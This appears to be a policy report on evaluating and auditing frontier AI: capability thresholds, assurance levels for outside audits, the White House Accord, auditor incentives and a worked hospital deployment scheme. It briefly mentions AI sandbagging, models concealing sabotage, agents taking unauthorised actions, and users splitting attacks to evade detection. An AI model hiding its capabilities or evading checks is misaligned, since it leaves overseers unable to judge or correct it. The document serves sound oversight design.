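An attacker who can recognise a success benefits from the higher figure. In METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, only seven of 12 company policies covered how to draw out a model's full capability. A model might also hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. As models approach a threshold, it becomes harder to rule out that they have crossed it. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that ruling this out for one of its research thresholds required assessments "more subjective than we would like". OpenAI handled this problem well in its response to Astra in August by treating failure to rule out the danger as a reason for stricter controls.

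A second problem, which better tests would not fix, is that a system can be deadly without being capable. MCAS would have scored zero on any test of weapons knowledge or hacking, but it was dangerous because of its authority over the aircraft. Under Google's framework, a model below every capability level poses an acceptable risk for deployment, because it should not be able to contribute substantially to the severe scenarios the framework covers. That is reasonable for bioweapons, and Google has other policies for other risks. But a hospital would be making a serious mistake if it took this finding to mean that the model was safe for any use.

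Crossing a threshold also shows little about how reliable a model is. A capability test measures whether a model can do something at all, while a hospital needs to know how often it fails. A model that builds a working cyberattack in one attempt out of 20 may be dangerous enough to need new safeguards, but a pharmacist couldn't use a model that gets one dose in 20 wrong. Astra's success against Zero Energy is no evidence that it can calculate a child's dose of paracetamol.

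### Combining capability with role

The two approaches can be reconciled if capability may raise the estimated severity but never counts as evidence of safety. An assessor would grade the harm from a failure in the system's role, grade the harm that the model's capabilities make possible outside that role, and use the worse of the two:

severity = max(harm from failure in the role, harm from misuse or unauthorised action)

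Two hospital AI systems show how this differs from using either approach alone. One is a weak model that recommends drug doses, and the other is GPT-6.2 Astra, which drafts notes of staff meetings.

| Rule | Weak model, drug doses | Strong model, meeting notes |
|---|---|---|
| Role only | Extensive evidence, independently confirmed | A few weeks of trial use |
| Capability only | No extra requirements | Safeguards for a Critical model |
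| Both | Extensive evidence, independently confirmed | Trial use for the notes, safeguards for the model |

The combined rule works well for the weak model. The model's low capability keeps the second grade low but does not affect the first, so the hospital needs as much evidence as it would for any other dosing system.

The rule is harder to apply to the strong model. Read literally, it would require the same evidence for writing meeting minutes as for a cyberweapon. Dividing the work between OpenAI and the hospital avoids this. OpenAI has to show once, for the model as a whole, that its safeguards against misuse and unauthorised action hold. The hospital has to show that the notes are good enough and that it has not weakened those safeguards.

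How much evidence the hospital has to provide also depends on what the note-taker can access. If Astra only receives a transcript and returns text, it can do little damage. If it logs in to the hospital's network as an agent to fetch recordings, an unauthorised action could reach patient records, even though the stated purpose is still meeting notes. Restricting its access is then a safeguard, and by Srivastava's reasoning somebody has to show that the restriction works.

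The rule counts a model's results on representative cases from the role, where a better model's advantage can appear. This addresses the possible objection that "never" is too strong because better models make fewer mistakes.

When Google clears a model because it scores below every threshold, it is using a lack of capability as evidence of safety. That is legitimate for the particular misuse it tested, but as with any safety claim, someone independent should confirm that the test drew out what the model can do. The more severe the harm the test is supposed to rule out, the more this matters.

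Anthropic's threshold for sabotage by an AI system already combines the two approaches. It applies when people rely heavily on a system with extensive access to sensitive assets, and the system is also moderately capable of acting on its own and concealing what it does. Because both conditions must hold, the threshold would not cover the weak dosing model. Requiring both is reasonable for sabotage, which takes some skill, but could not serve as a general rule.

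### How the frameworks scored

In December 2025 Stelling and colleagues, of the nonprofit SaferAI, graded the 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion a score, with reasons and supporting quotations. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

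| Area | Median | Best existing practice combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap was widest in governance, which includes oversight and audit. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. Stelling and colleagues found independent oversight largely absent. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" made it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept its commitments. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, so a verifier would often have had no clear limit to check against.

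The scores measure companies' written frameworks, and a company may do more or less than its framework promises. The grading also involved judgement. Standards that aviation took decades to develop are demanding for a young industry, but that concern applies less to the 54% figure, because every practice behind it was already in some company's framework.

California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, so vague wording now has legal consequences too. The law makes clear commitments more valuable to the public, but it also gives cautious companies a legal reason to avoid them.

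Outside checking has increased since the study. Anthropic now plans to commission a third party roughly once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures, though not whether its decisions were right. Its outside reviewers must not have a financial interest in the company, and the trust must approve their selection. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how, in November 2026, the company began letting Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce work inside it to evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. These assessments could supply the independent evidence on safeguards that AISI's test did not. Six companies have also agreed to hire outside auditors under the White House Accord.

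Not all of the commitments have become stronger. Anthropic now promises to delay development only in limited circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead or strong evidence that all its leading rivals have contained the risk. Google still plans to involve outsiders only "where required or appropriate".

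## Outside audits of frontier AI companies

An outside audit of an AI company can mean three weeks of testing one model, or several years inside the company with the right to examine anything. Both end in a report by an independent organisation, so a reader who doesn't know which kind of audit was done may trust the report too much.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to verify what a company claims about safety and security, and to compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence a reader can have in the auditor's conclusions.

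### Four levels of assurance

| | AAL-1 (limited) | AAL-2 (moderate) | AAL-3 (high) | AAL-4 (very high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | One system | One or more systems, and wider company practices | The whole company | The whole company, including possible deception |
| Access | Several versions of the system through an interface, and a little internal information | Some of the system's internals, safety documents, decision records and staff | All models, training data, decisions and relevant staff | The same, plus tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections |
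| What the auditor assumes | The company's statements are true | The samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving anyone | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Nobody has an unknown way to evade the checks |
| Duration | Weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Rough cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |

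Suppose a company claims that it has only released models that had passed its cybersecurity tests. At AAL-1, auditors can run their own cyber tests on the latest model, read a description of its safeguards and interview a few key staff. They have to take the company's word that earlier models went through the same process and that customers are using the version the auditors tested. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that this level of review would not count as an audit in some other professions.

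At AAL-2, the auditors would also repeat a sample of the company's own tests, read its release checklists, and ask people in several departments how releases happen in practice. They would compare statistical signatures of the tested and released models to check that they match. These steps could expose careless work or a company that reported only its best results, but a company that kept a false set of records might still fool the auditors.

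AAL-3 auditors could examine any model, including those that only the company's staff use, and would track the company's computing power to look for undisclosed training runs. At AAL-4, they would assume the company might be trying to cheat. Several teams would check the same claims separately, visit data centres without warning, and take apart samples of hardware to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues borrow this level of confidence from arms control and suggest it could one day help the United States and China verify an agreement on AI safety.

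### Auditing more than the model

The wider scope of the higher levels matters because auditors can assess one model correctly and still overlook risks elsewhere in the company. A developer runs many models at once, so an audit of the public one may miss an internal research model with fewer safeguards. A company can also protect its public interface well but guard its model weights badly, and anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the safeguards that the auditors approved.

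Parts that are safe on their own can be dangerous in combination. A user might split a cyberattack into harmless-looking requests and send them from several accounts, so that no single conversation looks suspicious. Tests of the model's refusals would not show whether the company could detect such an attack.

Findings also go out of date. A new tool or a looser filter can change what a system does even if the model stays the same. Similarly, Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS covered an earlier version than the one the FAA certified. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each conclusion to come with a list of the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to lapse when these change materially. There is still no agreed threshold for a material change.

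### Why AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not ready

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

The hardest problem is completeness. Auditors at these levels have to know that the company has not left out anything important, which is difficult to prove. One approach is compute accounting, in which auditors compare the work the company's chips could have done with the work the company reports.

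Suppose, for illustration, that a company has 100,000 chips and the auditors can account for 98% of their time over a year. The other 2% is equivalent to 2,000 chips running all year, or about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the unexplained time is enough for

2,000 × 3.15 × 10⁷ × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations

That is two and a half times the training computation at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk, so even a thorough account could miss a large hidden model. Some dangerous acts, such as switching off a safety feature or carrying model weights out on a USB stick, use almost no computing power. To catch these, Brundage and colleagues suggest paying whistleblowers.

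Secrecy is another obstacle, because the information auditors most need is often what the company most needs to protect. Cryptography may eventually help. With a zero-knowledge proof, a company can prove a statement about private data without revealing the data, but the method still takes too much computation to be practical at scale. Anthropic and the UK's AISI have tested software called PySyft that lets a developer and an evaluator keep their secrets from each other during a test, though only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

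Auditors also need to know that their findings still hold between visits. Brundage and colleagues propose one-way devices that would send a small, agreed amount of information out of a data centre, perhaps enough to show that it is still running an audited model and has not started training a new one. A simpler method is to station auditors inside the company, as American regulators do at nuclear plants and the largest banks. The evaluators who began working inside OpenAI in November 2026 are a step towards this, but an AAL-3 auditor would also need authority to examine any system or decision.

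### Confidence in the audit and severity of harm

An AAL grades the audit, whereas a design assurance level sets the evidence required for a piece of aircraft software. Auditors could conclude in an AAL-3 audit that a company's safeguards are terrible, and a very careful company might have only an AAL-1 report. If a company advertises its level without the auditors' conclusion, customers learn nothing about whether its systems are safe.

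Severity should still help to determine which level a company needs. Brundage and colleagues describe a trade-off between the cost of an audit and the cost of its mistakes. If a company fixes the flaws that auditors find, a higher level is worth paying for when

extra cost < P(serious flaw) × extra chance of finding it × harm prevented

An AAL-2 audit might cost $700,000 more than the cheapest AAL-1 audit. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a serious flaw, and AAL-2 raises the chance of finding it from 30% to 60%. The more expensive audit is then worthwhile if the flaw would do more than

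$700,000 / (0.05 × 0.3) ≈ $47 million

of harm. These probabilities are invented, and nobody has measured how many flaws an audit at each level would find. The company's own estimate of its chance of a serious flaw can't settle the matter either, since that is part of what the auditors are there to check.

The calculation also shows why companies should not choose their own assurance level. The developer pays for the audit, but much of the harm from a cyberattack or a pandemic would fall on other people, so a developer that counted only its own losses would often buy too little assurance. Brundage and colleagues add that higher levels may be appropriate where companies have strong incentives to cut corners.

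They define frontier AI as general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best, and recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for it. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, which might mean those that had a system within three months of the state of the art in the past year. They deliberately leave open when a company should move to AAL-3. Using closeness to the state of the art, like using companies' own capability thresholds, is a sensible way to decide whom to audit first. But they recognise that it would leave out a dangerous specialised biology model that scores badly on general benchmarks.

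### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, six developers signed an agreement with President Trump that includes outside audits but sets no level of assurance. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a four-point plan. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists the four layers as controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight:

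- **Controls.** Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, meaning whether they behave as intended, and tries to stop them from breaking into technical systems.
- **Internal monitoring.** A team inside the company, with enough authority to act, deals with the risks it finds.
- **Outside assessment.** Auditors or evaluators from outside examine whether the controls work.
- **Board oversight.** An independent committee of the board reviews the findings and the company's response.

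The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post) and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) give the timetable the White House announced for SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
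|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent board members review its compliance |

The deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for setting standards for the controls the auditors will examine. The board committees are supposed to meet by the later deadline. An auditor hired on 31 December might complete a short AAL-1 assessment by then, but an AAL-2 audit takes months. The first board reviews will therefore probably rely mainly on what the companies say about themselves.

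### What the Accord leaves undefined

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord does not define who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could both have an external auditor even if one hired a specialist group for several months and the other asked the firm that had helped design its controls to examine only one of those controls.

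The scope of the audits is just as open. The December announcement refers to an auditor who will "monitor model safety", which could mean watching models continuously. Desai describes the job as assessing whether a company's controls work. Neither description makes clear whether auditors may examine models the company uses only internally, or the security of its model weights. Stan notes that the commitments remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline.

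The Accord has no announced penalties. Duball reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". A company that missed every deadline might embarrass itself, but the Accord gives nobody the power to fine it or stop a release.

Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so tighter rules on qualifications could bring it business and keep out competitors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another working auditor, openly acknowledges this interest. Its summary says that a credible market protects the public and keeps careful auditors from being undercut. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that evaluate, certify or insure AI systems, which could also gain from more auditing.

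The criticism can still be right despite these interests, and anyone can check whether the Accord defines an auditor. The interests are a better reason to be sceptical about the proposed solutions, particularly if a proposed qualification matches what the critic already sells. Desai also argues that assurance should remain practical for smaller developers, which is a useful test of any such rule.

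The Accord has a reasonable defence. Congress has not agreed on a federal law, and six competing companies accepted these commitments without one. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called them "a start". Writing every detail into law would also have drawbacks in a field that changes this quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that rigid standards can turn an audit into box-ticking, but also that overly flexible ones let companies shop for a favourable opinion. The Accord is plainly at the flexible end. A few basic rules, such as a ban on auditing controls that the auditor helped design, would not go out of date with the next model.

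### State and federal alternatives

Connecticut has taken another approach, with a pilot programme for approved verifiers who are subject to conflict-of-interest rules. The provision in House Bill 5222 replaced an earlier version in Senate Bill 5. Approving verifiers in advance addresses one of the Accord's main gaps, because a developer can't satisfy the programme by hiring just anyone.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a federal law to make outside scrutiny of frontier developers compulsory. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The law would add a legal duty and a consequence for failing an assessment, both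 of which the Accord lacks.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), meaning rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain, often by burdening smaller rivals. The concern is legitimate, because an audit that costs $1 million is a minor expense for a company that trains frontier models but could ruin a start-up, and Anthropic would benefit from having fewer competitors.

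A law limited to frontier developers would avoid most of that burden. The objection also applies to the Accord, under which companies set their own internal standards and hire their own auditors. That gives them more influence over the result than they would have if a regulator did both. Whether a law amounted to capture would depend more on who set the standards, who selected the auditors and which companies were exempt than on who proposed it.

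### When the audited company pays

Auditors may want to please the company that pays them, and neither a legal duty nor a list of approved auditors removes this conflict of interest. The best evidence on how much it matters comes from factories in India.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment in the state of Gujarat, which required plants with a high potential for pollution to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, who reported the plant's emissions to the state regulator.

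The experiment covered 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, continued under the old system. For the other half, the researchers and the regulator changed the arrangement in several ways:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a fixed rate.
- They sent other technical staff to repeat a random selection of the measurements, which they called back-checks.
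- In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors typically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were usually higher. They reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the soot and dust from chimneys, but back-checks found that 59% did.

Auditors under the new arrangement were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Harvard Business School's *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, a summary for managers, instead describes audits under the old system as 80% more likely to be falsely favourable. That understates the difference. If the new arrangement cut the rate by 80%, the old rate was

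1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5

times as high.

Plants under the new arrangement also reduced their pollution by a modest average of about 0.2 standard deviations, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. Honest reports apparently made plant operators expect the regulator to find out about serious violations.

Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully for the plants assigned to them at random, but continued to give false readings for plants that had hired them directly. Because the same auditors behaved differently when their incentives changed, they evidently knew how to measure emissions, and more training or a stricter entrance exam would not have solved the problem.

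Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so the Gujarat trial cannot show how much any single reform contributed. Central payment, for example, might have done little without the back-checks.

### From factories to AI companies

The incentive exists in AI. Developers take part in evaluations voluntarily and have a lot of control over the terms. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may avoid findings that could lose them access to future models. Even an evaluator that charges no fee faces this pressure, so paying auditors from a central fund would remove it only if developers also had to admit whichever auditor they were assigned.

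AI evaluators may be more honest than Gujarat's auditors were. Many work for nonprofits that have a strong interest in safety and get some of their funding from philanthropy. METR publicly reported a figure for AI acceleration that put Anthropic very close to one of its own thresholds, which an evaluator that only wanted to please the company would be unlikely to do. But these organisations are few and small, and a larger commercial market could attract firms that compete on price and convenience.

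Measurement is a bigger difference. A chimney has a legal emissions limit, and a second technician can repeat the measurement with the same equipment. "Adequate safeguards against cyberattack" has no agreed unit or limit, so two honest auditors could disagree. An auditor who wanted to please a developer could choose slightly easier tests or describe a weakness more gently, without having to invent a number, and a second auditor doing a back-check would struggle to show that this was deliberate. Back-checks in AI will work best on specific claims, such as whether a model refused a given set of requests or whether staff followed a release checklist.

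The number of audits matters too. Suppose a checker repeats one measurement in five. A Gujarat auditor who falsified ten readings would face a chance of

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

that the checker would repeat at least one of them. If a regulator instead repeated one whole AI audit in five, and each of the six companies had one audit a year, a dishonest auditor would have a 41% chance of escaping any check for four years. It would be better to repeat a fifth of the individual tests and document checks within every audit. Random selection would then deter cheating even though there are only a few companies.

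Gujarat's plants cut their pollution under a regulator that could punish them. The Accord has no such regulator, so making audits more honest might give boards and customers better information without changing what developers do.

### Comparing the remedies

Several reforms could protect auditors' independence, and they address different pressures.

| Remedy | What it would do | Main difficulty for frontier AI |
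|---|---|---|
| A regulator of auditors | Inspect their work and punish bad audits | Needs legislation and agreed standards |
| Pooled fees, with assigned auditors | Remove the need to please a client to be paid or rehired | Few auditors, and developers control access |
| Rotation | Limit how long an auditor works with one client | New auditors have to learn a complicated company from the beginning |
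| Cooling-off periods | Stop people from moving straight between auditor and developer | Excludes some of the few available experts |

Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit regulator of AI auditors, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. The regulator could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. It could pay more than government salaries, which would help it compete with AI companies for staff. To reduce the risk of capture, a significant share of its board would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries, and several governments might appoint members.

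Such a body could also run accreditation, with a basic qualification and extra ones for subjects such as cybersecurity or biosecurity. This would stop unqualified firms from selling superficial audits. But accreditation mainly tests competence, and a lack of competence was not the problem in Gujarat. The regulator would add more by having a second auditor repeat part of the work with the same access, then publishing how often the two auditors agreed.

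Pooled fees address the payment problem most directly. The money could come from a levy on developers, customers in high-risk industries or insurers. A levy of $1 million on each of the six signatories would pay for about six basic AAL-2 audits a year. Insurers have a financial reason to want accurate assessments, but only of losses they might have to cover. A catastrophe too large for any policy would matter less to them than to the public, so they should not be the only ones to fund or instruct auditors.

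Brundage and colleagues do not yet recommend a particular payment model because there is little evidence on the alternatives. They would require someone other than the developer to pay auditors at AAL-3, but not at the lower levels. The Gujarat case is a reason to require this at the lower levels too. Auditors there falsified simple measurements, and auditors at AAL-1 and AAL-2 would have less access and fewer colleagues checking their work than those at AAL-3.

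Financial auditing already uses rotation. In the United States, the partner who leads a listed company's audit must step down after five years, and EU law generally requires such companies to change audit firms after ten. Rotation is in tension with AAL-3, which depends on an auditor getting to know a company over several years. Replacing only the lead auditor would preserve more of that knowledge than changing firms, but the audit firm would still want to keep the client.

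Cooling-off periods are difficult because there are so few specialists. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. Many other experts own shares in the companies. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a recent employee of a developer could do a narrow technical job on an audit but not lead it, and that lead auditors should own no direct stake in the company they examine.

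The small market also makes it hard to limit an auditor's dependence on one client. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An auditor that worked only for the six signatories and earned the same amount from each would get nearly 17% of its income from each. It would need other business to stay below the limit, and consulting for the same companies would create a new conflict of interest.

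The Gujarat experiment tested assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so a scheme for AI should start by combining all three. It should also use cooling-off rules to address conflicts of interest from jobs and shares, which a central fund would not affect. Brundage and colleagues called for progress by the end of 2026 on alternatives to having the audited company pay. The six signatories have the same deadline for hiring auditors, and under the December timetable each company will hire its own.

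## Designing a scheme for AI: a worked example

An outside audit can show that a developer guards its models well, but not whether a particular hospital should let one of them recommend drug doses. The hospital has to decide that for its own patients and staff. Three proposals from 2026 supply most of a method for making that decision.

### Three proposals, mostly untested

Srivastava's R-BED assesses a "configured system", meaning a model together with its instructions, tools, permissions, data, safeguards and setting. The assessor writes down specific claims about the system and gives each one of four statuses:

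- Supported: good evidence backs the claim, but only for the stated patients, versions, conditions and period.
- Refuted: the evidence shows that the claim is false.
- Unresolved: the evidence is missing or too weak.
- Not applicable: the assessor has given a written reason for leaving the claim out.

If a claim concerns a failure rate, the assessor must set the highest tolerable rate before testing. Srivastava illustrates this with an invented customer-service agent that must not pay refunds above a set amount. The highest tolerable failure rate is 10%. The agent pays no such refunds in 25 forced attempts, but the upper bound on its true failure rate is still 13.7%, so the claim stays unresolved. After 60 attempts without a failure, the upper bound falls to 6% and the claim is supported. An unresolved claim blocks full deployment if severe or irreversible harm could result from the claim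 being false.

R-BED also grades the independence of whoever produced the evidence. I0 is the team that builds or runs the system, and I1 is a separate team under the same managers. I2 is an independent part of the organisation with its own reporting line. I3 is an outside party with no commercial stake in the outcome.

Tan divides engineering work into small units and decides separately how AI may take part in each. The decision depends mainly on what kind of check is available. If a sound program can check every output against an approved rule, AI may do the work and the program accepts or rejects the output. If people can judge correctness only on a sample, a statistically calibrated filter may accept or reject outputs. Otherwise an authorised person accepts or rejects each draft. Some units keep an established conventional tool, and others exclude AI altogether. A more capable model may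 make AI worth using in more units, but it does not change which check a unit needs.

Tan also separates four kinds of evidence: mathematical proof, empirical data, a recorded decision by someone with the authority to make it, and engineering evidence, such as reviews and tests, that supports an assumption without proving it.

Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, argue that an institution should authorise only a specific use in a particular domain, not a model in general, because skill at one task is a poor guide to skill at another. They cite a field experiment in which consultants using AI did better on many tasks but were 19 percentage points less likely to solve one complex problem correctly. The fallacy in the title is treating an understanding of the model's inner workings as the deciding test. Hospitals rely on exams, supervised practice, monitoring and the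 power to withdraw a licence, and don't need a theory of a surgeon's brain before letting the surgeon operate.

The evidence for all this is thin. Srivastava lists seven hypotheses about whether R-BED works, and nobody has tested any of them. Konrad and colleagues offer an argument, supported by their own ratings of existing regulation. Only Tan reports a real trial, a structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a program that generated the part's shape, which passed all 23 automatic checks at the first attempt. In the later analysis, the main measure of stress, which excluded a zone around the clamped end, was only 53% of the allowable value. But that measure had changed by 26% when the calculation used a finer grid, exceeding the 5% tolerance fixed in advance, so Tan did not record a pass. The trial shows that people can follow the procedure and can keep to a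 threshold fixed early even when a result looks good. But it covered a single project, run by the method's own author, and did not use the statistical filter.

### Naming the role and grading the harm

The hospital's figures from here on are illustrative. Its dosing system recommends doses of 40 common medicines for adults on general wards, using each patient's weight, kidney results, allergies and current medicines. The system cannot place an order, and a pharmacist approves every dose before a nurse gives it. The note-taker turns the transcript of a staff meeting into draft notes for the chair to correct. It has no access to patient records.

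The description of the role must also include what the system may not do. Mukundan and colleagues cite a study of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits, in which 42% of the summaries contained invented details and 47% left out clinically relevant information, although the average potential harm was low. If staff started using the note-taker to summarise patients' histories, the hospital would have to grade that as a new use, even though the software was the same.

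R-BED has four classes of consequence, from low to severe. The worst credible result of a dosing error is a patient's death, which is class 4. Muddled meeting notes are class 1. The pharmacist's check does not lower the dosing class, for the reasons that applied to MCAS. *The Evidence Ladder* (2025), a proposal for AI that judges people, also takes account of whether a decision can be undone. The two uses differ widely on that measure too, since the chair can correct a wrong date in the notes the next day.

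Assessors will disagree about which harms are credible. One may worry about a single overdose, and another about a faulty unit conversion that affects every patient on a drug overnight. Each should write out the path to harm step by step, using only the access the system has. This rules out a scenario in which the note-taker poisons a ward, because it has no access that would let it take the first step. If a path holds up and the assessors still disagree, the hospital should use the higher grade until someone supplies evidence for the lower one, because a grade that is too low can leave a fatal error unexamined, which is worse than some unnecessary testing.

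R-BED uses stress scenarios for harms with no obvious upper limit, because an average loss is meaningless for them. A stress scenario is a severe but plausible event, and nobody has to assign it a probability. The hospital asks whether it could withstand the event and, if not, reduces its exposure. For example, it could limit how many patients the unit-conversion fault might affect by capping the number who receive doses before a pharmacist compares the day's totals with the usual pattern.

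The supplier and the manager who wants the system both gain from a low grade, so the patient safety office should set the grade. The outside verifier should review the office's reasoning before testing starts, because once the results are known, everyone can see which grade would let the system pass.

### From a tolerable rate to a number of cases

Suppose the hospital would use the system for 20,000 patients a year, with one recommendation each. At present, staff give a dangerous dose to 2 in every 10,000 such patients, or four a year. The hospital decides that the new arrangement must at least halve that rate, to no more than 1 in 10,000. It does not set a target of zero because no test could show that the system met it.

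A dangerous dose reaches a patient only if the system recommends it and the pharmacist then misses it. The hospital allows the system to recommend a dangerous dose in 1 in 1,000 cases and the pharmacists to miss 1 in 10 of those, which gives a combined limit of 1 in 10,000. It wants 95% confidence that the combined limit is met, so it splits the permitted 5% chance of a wrong conclusion equally between two tests. By the formula for failure-free trials, the system then needs 3,688 cases without a dangerous recommendation, compared with 2,995 for a single test at 95%. The pharmacists need to catch all 36 of 36 planted errors.

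During the test, the system makes recommendations from live records, but nobody on the ward sees them and staff prescribe as usual. At 20,000 patients a year, the test takes about 67 days. For the note-taker, the hospital tolerates one seriously misleading draft in ten. Showing at 95% confidence that it meets this limit requires 29 drafts without a seriously misleading one, which takes three weeks at ten meetings a week.

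The average failure rate can hide a dangerously high rate in a subgroup. If 2% of the patients have severe kidney disease, the test includes only about 74 of them, and 74 cases without a failure can rule out only failure rates of 1 in 20 or higher. The hospital could include many more of these patients in the test, but for now it excludes them from the role.

A good system can also fail by bad luck. One that errs once in 10,000 cases has a 31% chance of making at least one error in 3,688. The hospital could plan for about 5,570 cases and permit one error, which cuts this system's chance of failing to 11%. It must choose between the plans before it starts, because adding cases after an error would make a bad system more likely to pass.

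Cost is a fair objection, especially for small suppliers. If two reviewers each spend five minutes on a case, the test takes 615 hours of expert time. *The Evidence Ladder* suggests shared templates and pooled test sets. Five hospitals could contribute 738 cases each, but one hospital's cases alone would rule out only failure rates above 1 in 200, so pooling works only if the hospitals' patients and records are alike. A small firm could also begin with a less dangerous product, such as one that points out missing weights, but the evidence required for a given product should not be reduced to save money.

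### Other evidence, and who checks it

Even 3,688 clean cases provide little evidence about a tenfold overdose that happens once in a million cases. The hospital therefore adds a conventional program that blocks any dose above the maximum in an approved table. The evidence for both uses falls into Tan's four kinds.

| Kind of evidence | Dosing system | Meeting notes |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | The program blocks every dose above the table's maximum | None |
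| Data | 3,688 silent cases and 36 planted errors | 29 checked drafts |
| Authorised decision | The chief pharmacist approves the table and names who may accept doses | The chair accepts each set of notes |
| Engineering evidence | Review of the table, and tests with missing weights and mixed units | A check that the tool cannot open patient records |

The proof covers the program but not the dose table. In the wing trial, Tan's approved rule allowed for a misleading peak in stress where the wing was clamped, but the analysis produced another at the opposite end, which the rule did not cover. A dose table can have similar gaps. Checking against the maximum also doesn't catch a dose that is too low, or one that is normally safe but wrong for the particular patient, so the pharmacist has to catch those.

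Pharmacists should encounter the planted errors during ordinary shifts, at the usual pace. Srivastava would also measure how often reviewers reject correct recommendations, since a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every error without being useful. The scheme should also test the model and the staff together. Mukundan and colleagues describe an experiment with 1,298 people in which chatbots did well on medical scenarios alone, but people who used them identified the relevant conditions less accurately than people using their usual resources.

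The hospital runs the system, so its pharmacy department counts as I0 however honest its staff are. R-BED does not accept I0 evidence alone for severe harm. For a use that could kill, this scheme is stricter and requires the main test to have an I3 verifier whose pay does not depend on the result. That verifier should supply one of the two reviewers for every case, because a single dangerous recommendation changes the outcome and a spot check of a tenth of the cases would miss it nine times in ten. The patient safety office, at I2, can run the planted-error test. I0 evidence is enough for the meeting notes.

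### Limits and an expiry date

| | Dosing system | Meeting notes |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorises the use | Medical director, who neither bought nor tested the system | Office manager |
| Where it may run | Named wards, medicines and software version | Staff meetings only |
| Expires after | 180 days | 365 days |
| Suspended if | A dangerous dose reaches a patient, or pharmacists fail a repeat test | Someone gives it access to patient records |

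The expiry periods are R-BED's defaults. A severe use gets 180 days if its safeguards have passed independent tests, its evidence is current and staff would detect harm quickly. If any of these is missing, it gets 90 days. An authorisation also cannot outlast the evidence behind it. Srivastava did not derive the periods from data, so the hospital should adjust them as it learns.

Renewal does not require starting again, because the system makes nearly 10,000 recommendations in 180 days and reviewers can grade a random sample of them. Hospitals and regulators often neglect this kind of follow-up. Konrad and colleagues cite a review of 692 AI medical devices approved in the United States, in which the documents for only 62 included a forward-looking study of performance after release.

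Konrad and colleagues list six properties that a high-stakes use needs: a defined domain, independent checks, monitoring, a named party who is accountable, a way for people to challenge decisions, and a procedure for withdrawal. Strength in some does not make up for the absence of another. The dosing scheme so far lacks a way to challenge decisions, so the hospital gives patients and nurses the right to ask for a pharmacist's reasons and a second opinion. Applying the full list to meeting notes would be excessive, since the chair can change the notes.

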